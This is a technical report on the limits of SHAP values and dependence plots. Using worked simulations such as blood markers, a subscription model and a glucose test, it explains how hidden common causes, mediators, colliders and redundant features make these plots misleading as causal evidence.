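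Averaging does not reveal a true order among interchangeable features. Suppose one model relies more on radius and an equally good model relies more on perimeter. Any fixed ranking that puts one feature above the other must contradict one of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* states the theorem that when such pairs of models exist, no ranking can simultaneously match every model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features. A report should therefore list radius and perimeter as tied. The same paper found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

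### Accurate models of different types

Retraining one type of model doesn't show how much the plot depends on that type. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) used 24 datasets to make 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4% of these comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. SHAP values agreed much more between tree-based models than between tree-based and linear models.

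Part of the reason is that a linear model without product terms cannot represent interactions. If the outcome depends on education multiplied by experience, a boosted model can learn the product, while a linear model divides the credit among education, experience and any features correlated with them. More data will not remove this difference. The 35.4% may still overstate the problem, because the models agreed on a yes-or-no answer but could have given different probabilities, and SHAP values can differ because the outputs they explain differ.

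When the explanations of a boosted and a linear model differ, a pattern found with only one type of model needs more support before anyone describes it as a property of the data. The difference doesn't prove that either explanation is faulty.

### Why a high SHAP value is no reason to keep a feature

Analysts often shorten a list of features by dropping those with the lowest SHAP values. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, show how this can go wrong. Three independent features A, B and C add up to the outcome, apart from some noise. A fourth feature, S, is the sum of the same three plus its own noise. Ma and Tourani use Shapley's formula to divide a linear model's R², the share of variance it explains, among the four features:

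| Feature | Shapley value | R² of a model retrained without it |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.255 | 0.750 |
| A, B or C (each) | 0.165 | 0.625 |

With all four features, R² is 0.750. Removing S, the feature with the highest value, leaves R² unchanged, while removing any of the others lowers it. S has a high value because it is useful on its own, before the model has A, B and C.

The calculation retrains the model for every subset of features, whereas the SHAP values in a dependence plot come from a single trained model. A linear regression trained on all four features with enough data would give S a weight, and therefore a marginal SHAP value, of about zero. But XGBoost may still rely on S because it penalizes complexity. To find out whether a model needs a feature, the analyst has to retrain it without that feature and compare the two models' accuracy on new data.

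Removing one feature at a time can also mislead, because radius and perimeter can stand in for each other. Each looks unnecessary until both are removed. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know is to remove such features together and retrain the model.

### A procedure for checking a plot

Anyone with the training data can run the following checks. A reader of a published plot can ask whether the authors ran them.

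1. Find the redundant features. A table of ordinary correlations is a start, but it detects only straight-line relationships. Molnar and colleagues show two strongly dependent features with a correlation close to zero, and recommend adding scatter plots or a measure that detects curved relationships. Then cluster the features so that those carrying the same information are together. The shap package's function hclust can do this based on what the features reveal about the outcome.

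2. Retrain the model with different seeds and column samples. With XGBoost's default settings, each tree uses every row and column, so changing the seed alone has practically no effect. In their varied models, Caraker and colleagues let each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features, which forced different models to rely on different members of a cluster. Keep only the models that predict about as well as the original. Caraker and colleagues recommend at least five models to detect instability and 25 or more for an average. Retraining on resampled rows also shows how much the plot depends on the particular sample.

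3. Overlay the curves, using the same version of SHAP and the same background data for every model. If the curve for radius is steep whenever the curve for perimeter is flat, and the reverse, the models are trading credit between the two.

4. Mark the regions with little data. Hooker and Mentch draw each ICE curve as a solid line where the feature's value is plausible given the case's other features, and as a dashed line elsewhere. Real data require an estimate of what is plausible. They warn against averaging only the solid parts, because different cases would then contribute at different points, and the average could show the effect of another feature.

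5. Combine the features in each cluster. The simplest way is to add up their SHAP values for each case. In the rent example, floor area and bedrooms together get −500 for a small flat and +500 for a large one, which is correct even though the separate values are absurd. It is better still to treat the cluster as a single player in the SHAP calculation, so that its members always change together and impossible combinations within it never arise.

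Overlaying the curves often shows more variation than a single plot suggests. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) averaged the PDPs of all models whose error was within 5% of the best model's and drew a confidence band around the average. In 15 of the 29 datasets with results, less than 70% of the best model's curve lay inside the band. Some curves should fall outside it, because the band shows the uncertainty of the average rather than the range of individual curves, so drawing all the curves makes their disagreement easier to see.

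For step 4, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) offers a numerical alternative, which is to calculate how far SHAP values could move if a few imaginary cases were added to the tree's leaves. The added cases should affect a leaf with one mistyped flat strongly and a leaf with 500 flats hardly at all. So far, the exact calculation works for single trees but not for ensembles.

Combined features are harder to plot because a cluster has no single value to put on the horizontal axis. For two features, Molnar and colleagues suggest a two-dimensional ALE plot, which shows their joint effect as a surface. For larger clusters, the analyst can plot the combined SHAP value against one representative feature, and should label the plot as showing the cluster's effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends discussing conditional SHAP as well as marginal SHAP when features are correlated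 for a structural reason, such as one column being calculated from another.

### Stable curves and causes

When the PDPs of many good models agree, the curve is less likely to be an accident of one model. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) calls such agreement strong evidence that the effect is a stable characteristic of the underlying phenomenon. But as with interactions, a hidden cause can produce the same pattern in all the models.

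An experiment by Caraker and colleagues shows that SHAP results can be stable without being causally accurate. They simulated an outcome that depended on one feature and added a second feature that had no effect but was correlated with the first. At a correlation of 0.9, the ranking was perfectly stable for every method, yet the single best model gave the inactive feature 6.8% of the SHAP credit, and the average of varied models gave it 8.9%. At a correlation of 0.95, the averaged figure rose to 17.3%. Averaging gave the inactive feature more credit because some of the models had used it as a substitute for the active one.

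In that simulation, the features at least included the real cause. In the subscription example, a model without the customer's need as a feature has to rely on bug reports. If you retrained it a hundred times, every curve would slope upward, and so would their average.

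## Recognising a pattern produced by a common cause

An example with four variables is small enough to show exactly what the plots look like when a hidden common cause produces the pattern.

### Two markers of a hidden illness

Suppose a hospital has no record of how severe each patient's infection is. Severity (Z) raises the levels of two blood markers (X1 and X2) and lengthens the patient's stay (Y). With every variable expressed as a distance from its average, in arbitrary units:

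X1 = Z + e1

X2 = Z + e2

Y = Z + e3

Z and the noise terms e1, e2 and e3 are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The markers do not affect the length of stay.

Each marker has a variance of 2, one from severity and one from noise. Its covariance with the other marker is 1, and so is its covariance with Y, because they share only Z. The two markers are equally informative, so the best prediction gives them the same weight b. In a least-squares fit, the prediction b(X1 + X2) must have the same covariance with X1 as Y does:

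2b + b = 1, so b = 1/3

The best prediction is therefore (X1 + X2)/3. This model is additive, so with marginal SHAP the dots for each marker lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1/3, even though the causal effect of each marker is zero.

For a patient whose markers are 2 and 1, the model predicts a stay 1 unit longer than average. If someone enters −1 for the first marker, the prediction drops to the average. But a treatment that only removed this marker from the blood would leave the infection as severe as before, and the expected stay would still be 1 unit longer than average. The model would be wrong because it was trained on patients whose markers rose and fell with the severity of their infection.

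Conditional SHAP does not solve the problem. It gives the first marker a value of 5x1/12 − x2/12, and the dots rise by 3/8 per unit of x1 on average, slightly more than with marginal SHAP.

The slope depends on which other columns the model has:

| Features in the model | Slope for X1 | Causal effect of X1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| X1 and X2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| X1, X2 and a severity score as noisy as the markers | 1/4 | 0 |
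| X1, X2 and a severity score with a tenth of that noise variance | 1/13 | 0 |
| X1, X2 and severity itself | 0 | 0 |

Adding a rough measure of the common cause shrinks the false slope, but only an exact measure removes it. An analyst who controls for severity with a crude three-point scale, for example, may remove only part of the pattern.

### When one feature seems to drive another

Neither marker affects the other, but the plots also make it seem that they do. The best prediction of X2 from X1 has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of X1, which is 1/2. Predicting X1 from X2 also gives a slope of 1/2. If we read the plots of these two predictions causally, we would wrongly conclude that raising either marker by two units raises the other by one.

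If the slopes differ, the steeper one does not show the direction of influence. Suppose the noise in X1 has a variance of 4 instead of 1. The slope is then 1/5 when predicting X2 from X1 and still 1/2 when predicting X1 from X2, only because X1 has become a less reliable measurement.

Biologists face this problem when they try to work out which genes control the activity of others. Two established programs, GENIE3 and its successor GRNBoost, predict each gene's activity from that of all the other genes, then treat the genes most important to the prediction as the likely regulators (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *PSGRN*). They use importance scores from their own trees rather than SHAP values, but both measure what is useful for prediction.

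Experiments that suppress one gene at a time can test the results. On data from one human cell line, Song and colleagues scored each method by how much suppressing a supposed regulator changed the activity of its supposed target. GRNBoost scored 0.12, while picking the 1,000 most strongly correlated pairs of genes scored 0.29.

Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested GRNBoost2, which uses boosted trees, on simulated networks of ten genes. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the lowest of five methods. Comparing average gene activity with and without a given gene suppressed scored 0.80. They attribute GRNBoost2's low score to its tendency to report links backwards. In real melanoma cells, it listed some genes known to respond to the gene STAT1 as regulators of it.

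These errors were mostly about the direction of a real causal link, whereas neither of the two markers affects the other. A prediction cannot show which situation applies, and the difference matters for treatment. *AI and computational methods for reconstructing cell-state-specific gene regulatory networks* points out that a gene that drives drug resistance calls for different action from one that merely marks it.

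### An interaction between two features that have no effect

A hidden cause can also produce an interaction. Suppose the markers are the same as before, but Z is now an unrecorded hormone level that is harmful when very high or very low, so that Y = Z² + e3.

Among patients with given marker values, Z is normally distributed with a mean of (X1 + X2)/3 and a variance of 1/3. The average of a squared variable is its mean squared plus its variance, so the best prediction is

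E[Y | X1, X2] = (X1 + X2)²/9 + 1/3 = X1²/9 + X2²/9 + 2X1X2/9 + 1/3

The term 2X1X2/9 is a real interaction in the model. With marginal SHAP, the interaction value is (x1x2 + 1)/9 for each marker, or twice that for the whole joint effect. On a plot of this joint effect, the dots for patients with X2 = 2 rise by 4/9 for each unit of X1, and those for patients with X2 = −2 fall by the same amount. It looks as if the second marker determines whether the first is harmful or protective, but changing either or both markers would not change Y.

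The interaction arises because both markers are evidence of the hormone level. If both are 3, the hormone level is probably about 2, well above average. If one is 3 and the other is −3, the best estimate is an average level. A high X1 is therefore a bad sign only when X2 is high too.

This interaction would pass the checks described in the section on interaction plots, because the model predicts better with it. The best model with the interaction explains 29.6% of the variance in Y, while the best additive model explains 26.7%.

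Correlated features can produce a different kind of false interaction, which better modelling can reduce. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) describes how a model can approximate one feature's curved effect by combining that feature with a correlated one. The paper's remedy is to favour features already used higher up the same branch when growing trees. In simulations with no true interactions, *Benchmarking Statistical Methods for Environmental Chemical Mixtures* found that a penalised regression selected 3.6 false pairs on average when the effects were linear and 6.6 when they were curved. Better modelling cannot remove the interaction in the hormone example, because the best possible predictor contains it.

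### The subscription simulation

The bug-report plot at the start of this report comes from a simulation with several common causes, some of them hidden from the model. Dillon and colleagues generated 10,000 customers from the following graph:

| Variable | Direct influences on it |
|---|---|
| Sales calls, economy, time since last upgrade | None |
| Product need (hidden) | Sales calls |
| Monthly usage | Product need |
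| Bugs faced (hidden) | Monthly usage |
| Bugs reported | Bugs faced, product need |
| Discount | Product need |
| Advertising spend | Monthly usage, time since last upgrade |
| Interactions with the customer | Sales calls |
| Renewal | All of the above except bugs reported and advertising spend |

The XGBoost model was trained on the eight visible features. Its trees were at most two splits deep, and training stopped when the error on held-out customers no longer improved. The SHAP values are in log-odds. They are path-dependent because the code supplies no background data.

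To find the true effect of a feature, Dillon and colleagues reran the simulation with that feature set to one value for every customer, recorded the share who renewed, and repeated this for a range of values. They then drew the resulting curve over the SHAP dots.

| Feature | SHAP dots | True effect | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Rise | Zero | Hidden product need |
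| Discount | Fall | Small and positive | Hidden product need |
| Advertising spend | Rise | Zero | Monthly usage and last upgrade, both measured |
| Economy | Rise | Rises similarly | No important difference |

(The model also underestimates the effect of sales calls, because it includes one of their consequences as a feature.)

In the simulation's code, one extra unit of product need, the hidden influence, directly raises a customer's log-odds of renewal by 1.26, while each bug the customer encounters lowers them by only 0.0175. Customers who need the product more also report a larger share of the bugs they encounter. Bug reports are therefore mainly a sign of need, and the harm done by the bugs themselves barely affects the plot.

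The common cause reverses the sign of the discounts' apparent effect. Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem unlikely to renew. On average, a customer whose need is one unit below zero gets a discount about 12 percentage points larger than a customer whose need is one unit above zero. The larger discount raises the log-odds of renewal by 0.04, but the lower need reduces them by 2.52. Without data on need, the model associates large discounts with customers leaving.

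The economy is the exception because the simulation draws its value at random for each customer, independently of need and of every other feature. Moving from the worst economy to the best raises the log-odds by 0.7. Dillon and colleagues note that such independent features are uncommon outside experiments.

### Hidden and measured common causes

The data contain enough information to correct the mistake about advertising, but not those about bug reports and discounts. Only monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade influence advertising spend, and the data include both. Among customers with the same usage and upgrade date, those who saw more advertising renew no more often. This comparison can reveal that advertising has no effect, and double machine learning, a method for estimating causal effects, gives that result in this simulation.

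For bug reports and discounts, an analyst would have to compare customers with the same product need, but nobody recorded that need. Methods that assume all common causes are measured will also fail here.

A hidden common cause does no harm if the measured variables block every route by which it connects the feature to the outcome. For example, product need also influences advertising, because people who need the product use it more and the company advertises more to heavy users. This influence passes entirely through usage, so comparing customers with equal usage removes it. Janzing and colleagues give a similar example, in which a hidden variable influences several features but affects the outcome only through measured features.

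The clustering used to find redundant features can give false reassurance when a common cause is unmeasured. In the shap package's clustering, advertising spend is close to monthly usage and last upgrade, which correctly suggests a measured common cause. Discounts and bug reports seem fairly independent of the other features, but their plots are the most misleading. The clustering misses their connection to product need because the data has no column for it.

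In *ConfoundingSHAP*, Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct way to find measured common causes. For any set of columns, they take the difference in outcome between treated and untreated people who match on those columns, then subtract the effect estimated with all the columns. They call the remainder confounding bias, and use Shapley's formula to divide the bias of the unadjusted comparison among the columns.

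In the invented sample of 100 customers from the first section, need accounted for the whole 36-point gap in renewals between those who reported many bugs and those who reported few. If the data included a column for need, the method would attribute all 36 points to bias from need. Without that column, it would estimate a true effect of 36 points and no bias. This error is unavoidable because the method assumes that the columns include every common cause, as Brockschmidt and colleagues state.

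Authors use the term "confounding" differently. Dillon and colleagues refer to both observed and unobserved confounding, whereas *Feature salience* (2026) defines confounding in machine learning as the effect of an unobserved variable. Describing a dataset as having "no confounding" may therefore mean only that no important variable is missing, and the dataset could still produce a plot like the one for advertising.

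### Why trees use advertising when it has no effect

Both real causes behind the advertising pattern were among the model's features, so the model could have ignored advertising spend. It still used advertising spend because that one column summarises both causes.

In the simulation's code, the company's spending on a customer is about 95% of the customer's monthly usage, which lies between 0 and 1. The company adds 1 to this if the last upgrade was between one and two time units ago, and 2 if it was more recent. Heavy users and customers with a recent upgrade are both more likely to renew, and a single split at spending of 0.6 puts both groups on the same side. A split on usage would miss light users with a recent upgrade, and a split on upgrade date would miss heavy users whose last upgrade was long ago.

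Such a shortcut is useful when trees are only two splits deep and training stops once extra trees no longer help. These limits are forms of regularisation, which restricts a model's complexity so that it does not learn noise.

*Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016) named the bias that such limits can cause "regularization-induced confounding". In *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference*, Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017) demonstrated it in tree ensembles using simulated data on a heart drug. Patients were at high risk when their systolic blood pressure was high relative to their diastolic pressure, and doctors mostly gave the drug to those patients. A tree needs many splits to represent a comparison between two measurements, but one split on the drug separates most high-risk patients from the rest. The model's estimate of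 the drug's effect therefore included some of the difference in risk.

The drug's true effect was 1. Across 200 simulated datasets of 250 patients each, a standard Bayesian tree ensemble had an average error of 0.27, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 65% of the time, even though the features included every common cause. Hahn and colleagues then added each patient's estimated probability of receiving the drug as another feature, which gave the trees an equally simple way to represent the doctors' choices. The average error fell to 0.14, and the intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time.

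Hahn and colleagues designed the example to be difficult for trees, so errors will often be smaller elsewhere. But weak common causes can also be a problem. *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) examines variables that strongly predict who gets a treatment but only weakly predict the outcome. A regularised model may largely ignore such variables because they add little to its accuracy, and the estimated treatment effect then includes their influence on the outcome.

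### Signs that should raise suspicion

Most warning signs come from knowing how the data arose or from comparing several models. The following deserve attention:

- Someone chose the feature's value with the outcome in mind. Sales staff gave discounts to customers they expected to lose, and doctors give drugs to patients they expect to do badly. Hahn and colleagues call this targeted selection and suspect that it is common. It can make a helpful action look harmful.
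- The slope contradicts what people know about the process. Few engineers would believe that bugs persuade customers to stay. However, a plausible slope is no evidence that the pattern is causal. As Dillon and colleagues point out, nothing seems odd about advertising increasing renewals, and a company might find out otherwise only after spending the money.
- Several features that could reflect the same underlying condition slope in the same direction, and each slope shrinks when another of them enters the model. The two blood markers behave like this.
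- The slope changes sign when the analyst adds a plausible common cause. In *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025), an analysis of real sales data produced an effect with the correct sign once it included several confounders. A change can also have other explanations, since adding a consequence of the feature can hide a real effect.
- The feature predicts something it cannot have influenced. If the hospital measured X2 a week before X1, then X1 cannot have affected it, but the slope of 1/2 would still be there.

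A plot with none of these signs may still be misleading. The discount plot would look much less suspicious to someone who didn't know how the sales staff set discounts.

### Why no plot can rule out a hidden cause

Different causal structures can produce identical data. In the three scenarios below, the markers are still X1 = Z + e1 and X2 = Z + e2, but the outcome arises differently in each.

| World | How the outcome arises | Effect on Y of raising X1 by 1 |
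|---|---|---|
| A | Y = Z + e3 | 0 |
| B | Y = (X1 + X2)/3 + new noise with a variance of 4/3 | +1/3 |
| C | Y = −X1 + 2Z + e1 + e3 | −1 |

World A is the original example. In world B, the markers affect the outcome, and Z influences it only through them. In world C, raising X1 lowers Y, but Z and a second hidden cause, e1, raise both X1 and Y, which hides this effect.

In all three worlds, X1, X2 and Y are normally distributed with variances of 2, and every pair has a covariance of 1. For normal variables with known averages, these numbers describe the data completely. The same training procedure would therefore produce the same models in each world, with the same accuracy and the same SHAP plots. The slope of 1/3 is the correct causal effect in world B, but it is a false positive in world A and has the wrong sign in world C. Other plots of the data, such as PDPs, ALE plots or interaction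 plots, would not distinguish the worlds either.

These worlds are a simple case of a general result. Pearl divides questions into three levels: which things occur together, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a shop doubling a price. The shop cannot work out the effect from its sales records alone, because customers may react to the new price in ways the records do not show.

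Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) formalise this hierarchy in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises their theorem that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to questions about interventions. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) finds a related limit in health records, which mix the patient's physiology with the process of care.

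The theorem applies to data without further assumptions, but outside knowledge can rule out some of the possible worlds. For example, a customer's product need does not affect the regional economy, which is one reason to trust the economy plot more than the discount plot. In the marker example, an experiment that raised X1 in randomly chosen patients would distinguish the three worlds, because Y would stay the same in A, rise in B and fall in C.

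## When a feature is a consequence of another feature or of the outcome

The plots for the two blood markers are misleading because the hospital has no column for severity, but including a column can also make a plot misleading. Part of a feature's effect can vanish from its plot when the model also includes a consequence of that feature, and a harmless feature can look protective when the model includes a consequence of the outcome.

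### Sales calls and the contacts they lead to

The subscription simulation contains a mediator. Sales calls lead to further interactions with the customer, and both columns are in the model. In the simulation's code, each extra call raises the log-odds of renewal in three main ways:

| Route | Change in log-odds per call |
|---|---|
| Directly | 0.035 |
| Through interactions | 0.105 |
| Through product need (hidden) | about 0.126 |

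The total is about 0.27. Sales calls look much weaker than that on the dependence plot because, as Dillon and colleagues explain, XGBoost attributed most of their effect to the interactions column. It could easily do so because the number of interactions is the number of calls plus a small random extra. That extra is zero for about 82% of customers, so the two columns are identical for them.

Dillon and colleagues retrained the model with sales calls as its only feature, and the new plot agreed better with the true curve. They say that dropping interactions from the model would recover the full effect, but that alone would probably have missed part of it. Sales calls increase product need, and discounts, monthly usage and bug reports all carry information about that need. The one-feature model works here only because the simulation assigns calls at random, so calls and renewal have no common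 cause.

Mediators can also make a whole group of real measurements look unimportant. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, predicted relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Their best model had a C-statistic of 0.754, which fell only to 0.731 without the genetic data. But genes may influence how far a tumour has advanced, and tumour stage was also a feature. An ordinary Shapley division of the model's performance gave 0.130 to the genes and 0.091 to stage. When the researchers allowed only orderings in which the genes become known before stage, the genes' share rose to 0.173 and stage's fell to 0.062. The model was the same both times, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption that genes influence stage. The researchers warn against reading even the second set of values causally without further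 assumptions.

### Direct and total effects

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, in *Causal Dependence Plots* (2024), use an invented example in which the direct and total effects of a feature have opposite signs. Parental income P influences school funding F, and both influence a graduate's starting salary S. Apart from some random noise,

F = 2P³

S = F − P²

Suppose parental income rises from 0.5 to 1, in arbitrary units.

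| | Income | Funding | Average salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Income rises, funding stays the same | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Income rises, funding rises with it | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The direct effect, with funding held at its old value, is −0.75. The total effect is +1.00, because the extra funding adds 1.75.

A model that learned the salary formula perfectly would output F − P². This model is additive, so the marginal SHAP values for income lie on the curve 0.75 − P², which falls from +0.50 to −0.25 over the same range. The curve accurately shows the direct effect, but somebody deciding whether to raise parents' incomes would want the total effect.

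People usually mean the total effect when they say that one thing causes another. For example, the 2021 paper *Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research* points out that the direct effect of the COVID-19 virus on death would be small if one controlled for low blood oxygen, lung scarring, blood clots and inflammation, yet nobody concludes that the virus is nearly harmless.

### Causal dependence plots

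To show the total effect of a feature on a model's predictions, an analyst has to specify how the other features would change when that feature changes. The causal dependence plot of Loftus and colleagues gets this information from a separate causal model of the features. That model need not include the outcome and only has to cover the plotted feature and the features it influences.

1. Choose a case and a new value for the feature.
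2. Use the causal model to work out what the case's other features would then be, keeping whatever is peculiar to that case.
3. Enter the whole altered row into the predictive model and record the output.
4. Repeat this over a range of values to get a curve for each case, then average the curves.

For example, suppose a graduate's parental income is 0.5 and their school's funding is 0.35, 0.10 more than the formula gives. If income rises to 1, the causal model sets funding to 2 + 0.10 = 2.10. The perfect salary model then predicts 2.10 − 1 = 1.10 instead of 0.10, an increase of 1.00. An ICE curve for the same graduate keeps funding at 0.35, so the prediction falls by 0.75.

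Loftus and colleagues call the plot of these curves a total dependence plot. They also define a direct version, which changes the feature, lets its consequences change, and then resets those consequences to their original values. They prove that this version is identical to a PDP with its ICE curves. After the reset, the row differs from the original only in the chosen feature, so it is the same row that an ICE curve uses. A PDP therefore always has a causal meaning: it shows the direct effect of a feature on the model's output. Loftus and colleagues stress that this may differ from the feature's effect on the real outcome.

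Their own random forest learned from data in which the true direct effect of income on salary is negative, but its PDP for income rises. Funding stays close to 2P³ in those data, so there are practically no graduates with an income of 1 and funding of 0.25. The forest fills this gap with averages from other cases, as in the simulations by Hooker and Mentch. High-income graduates mostly had well-funded schools and high salaries, so raising only the income value can raise the prediction.

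Ordinary accuracy checks do not reveal the mistake. Loftus and colleagues found no trend when they plotted the forest's errors against income and funding. The errors showed a trend only when they changed income in the causal model and let funding and salary change in response. SHAP and ALE plots of the forest looked much like its PDP and rose less steeply than the total dependence plot.

The choice of plot can change the conclusion on real data too. For a neural network that predicts the level of one protein in human cells from the levels of others, the total dependence plot for the protein PKA rises, while the PDP, ALE and SHAP plots fall overall. PKA influences several of the other features, and only the total dependence plot includes how they change when PKA changes.

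The rising curve can be trusted only as far as the causal graph used to draw it. Loftus and colleagues examined a model that classifies breast tumours, where an algorithm could not determine whether cell size influences cell shape or the reverse. They drew the plots for cell shape under both directions and with no link, and the total dependence plot changed the most. It is sensible to draw the plot for each plausible graph.

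### Breakfast as protection against diabetes

The direction of influence matters even more when the outcome causes one of the features. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who ignores instructions and eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The test result is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

C is the grams of carbohydrate in the patient's breakfast, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they ate.

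Suppose the test result is 125. How likely diabetes is depends on how much of that result the breakfast accounts for:

| Carbohydrate | Expected result without diabetes | Expected result with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 93 | 133 | 95.5% |
| 60 g | 109 | 149 | 3.4% |

A model that predicts well must therefore lower its estimate as carbohydrate rises. In log-odds, the best possible model is 0.4G − 0.16C plus a constant. This model is additive, so on a marginal SHAP plot the dots for carbohydrate lie on a straight line that falls by 1.6 for every 10 grams. Each drop of 1.6 divides the predicted odds of diabetes by about five. Someone who read this line causally would wrongly conclude that eating more carbohydrate at breakfast protects against diabetes.

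The pattern arises because glucose is a collider, meaning that breakfast and diabetes both raise it. Among patients with the same glucose result, those who ate less are more likely to have diabetes, because breakfast explains less of their result. Statisticians call a feature like carbohydrate a suppressor. It has no association with the outcome by itself, but it helps the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. The bug reports are different because they are associated with renewals.

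A high glucose result is a consequence of the disease, just as fever is a consequence of infection, so the upward line for glucose is not causal either.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ordinary case. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need age to judge whether a reading is unusually high, and age then gets credit. The paper lists marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP, PDPs and permutation importance among the methods that give credit to features like age here, called suppressors, although for Shapley values this may depend on the value function.

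This complicates audits, because large SHAP values for sex may mean that the model is treating men and women differently without good reason, or that it is adjusting for a blood test whose normal range differs between them. More generally, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that explanation methods do not distinguish confounders from suppressors.

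If an analyst retrains the model with carbohydrate as its only feature, the slope disappears, which suggests suppression. But the same thing can happen with a drug that works. If doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients, it may seem to make no difference until severity is added to the model, and the slope that then appears is the real effect. The analyst can tell the two cases apart by knowing that food and diabetes both raise blood glucose.

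A collider can also bias a model without being a feature, if it was used to select the cases. *Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research* describes a well-known example. Among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers do not smoke are less likely to survive. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight, and the other causes are more dangerous. A small baby whose mother does not smoke probably has one of those other problems. A model trained only on small babies could therefore show smoking as protective, and none of the columns in the data would indicate why.

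### A real risk factor with the wrong sign

Breakfast has no effect on diabetes in the first simulation. Martin and Haufe's second simulation includes body mass index (BMI), which does have an effect, but that effect comes out with the wrong sign. The patients have fasted, and the model predicts diabetes from glucose, average blood sugar and BMI. Raising BMI from 25 to 35 raises the risk of diabetes from 12% to 27%. Diabetes raises both blood measurements, and BMI also raises them independently of diabetes.

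The Shapley values for BMI are mostly negative at high BMI, as if being heavier protected people from diabetes. This happens because average blood sugar rises with both BMI and diabetes. In the simulation's units, the expected average blood sugar of a person without diabetes is 11.25 at a BMI of 25 and 17.25 at a BMI of 35, and diabetes adds 10. A measured value of 19 therefore almost certainly means diabetes in the lighter person, but is unremarkable in the heavier one.

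These are conditional SHAP values, but marginal ones would not help. In the best possible model, which follows from the simulation's formulas, each unit of BMI adds 0.1 to the predicted log-odds because of the real risk. Near a BMI of 25, each unit also subtracts about 5.8 to correct the two blood measurements. This correction is far larger than the real effect, so the plot slopes downward.

Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each to see how one feature's regression slope changes when a second feature enters the model. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, adding it usually changed the slope substantially. When they instead simulated an intervention on the second feature, the slope stayed the same. The distortion is therefore not limited to the two diabetes examples, though randomly drawn systems cannot show how common it is in practice.

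### Correcting for colliders with cc-Shapley

The remedy that Martin and Haufe propose, cc-Shapley ("causal context Shapley"), changes what it means for the other features to be known. It keeps the weights of the ordinary Shapley formula. For feature X_j and a set S of other features, the contribution becomes

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The calculation treats the feature of interest as observed and the others as set by intervention. In the breakfast example, setting the glucose result cuts its links to both breakfast and diabetes. Knowing what the patient ate then gives no information about diabetes, so carbohydrate gets a value of zero. Glucose keeps its positive value. Nothing in the graph influences breakfast, so setting it is the same as observing it, and the correction for breakfast now counts towards glucose. In the second simulation, the values for BMI become positive at high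 BMI.

Martin and Haufe tried the method on measurements of eight proteins in human cells, with PKA as the outcome. On its own, a high level of the protein PKC goes with slightly higher PKA. Ordinary Shapley values made this relationship look mixed or even negative, while the cc-Shapley values kept it slightly positive. The graph links PKC to PKA through several colliders, which fits the explanation. However, the researchers computed both sets of values on data simulated from models they had fitted using that same graph, so the result cannot confirm that the graph is right.

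The main obstacle is that the method needs a graph. In the linear systems, an algorithm could recover the graph from the data because the relationships were linear and the noise was not normally distributed. In general, someone who knows the subject has to supply it. The method also assumes that no hidden variable influences several of the others, and it requires two trained models for every feature and every set of other features. Its values need not add up to the prediction, so they cannot replace SHAP values in a plot that divides a prediction into parts.

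The cc-Shapley values are not causal effects either. Glucose gets a positive value although it does not cause diabetes. In the two-marker example, intervening on X2 would leave the association between X1 and the length of stay unchanged. The cc-Shapley value of X1 would be x1/2, with a slope of 1/2 compared with 1/3 for marginal SHAP, although the true effect is zero. The method removes associations created by colliders but keeps those created by common causes.

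### Why adding features can make a plot less causal

Analysts often include every available column in the hope of accounting for every common cause. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) argues that extra variables can do harm. It lists colliders, mediators and the consequences of mediators as variables that may increase bias. It also discusses variables that create no bias of their own but amplify existing bias.

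The two-marker example can show this amplification. With X1 as the only feature, the slope is 1/2 and the true effect is zero. Suppose the laboratory then finds a record of e1, the error in each measurement of X1. With e1 as a second feature, the model can compute X1 − e1, which is exactly the severity of the infection. The unexplained variance in the length of stay falls from 1.5 to 1, so the model predicts better. But the slope for X1 doubles to 1, and e1 gets a slope of −1, which would wrongly suggest that a larger measurement error shortens the stay.

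Dillon and colleagues suggest that controlling for a feature is generally safer when its role is uncertain, because an unnecessary control tends to hide or split an effect, while omitting a necessary one tends to produce a false effect. This is reasonable when the feature is either a common cause or a mediator, but it fails for colliders. In the BMI simulation, including the two extra blood measurements made a harmful feature look protective.

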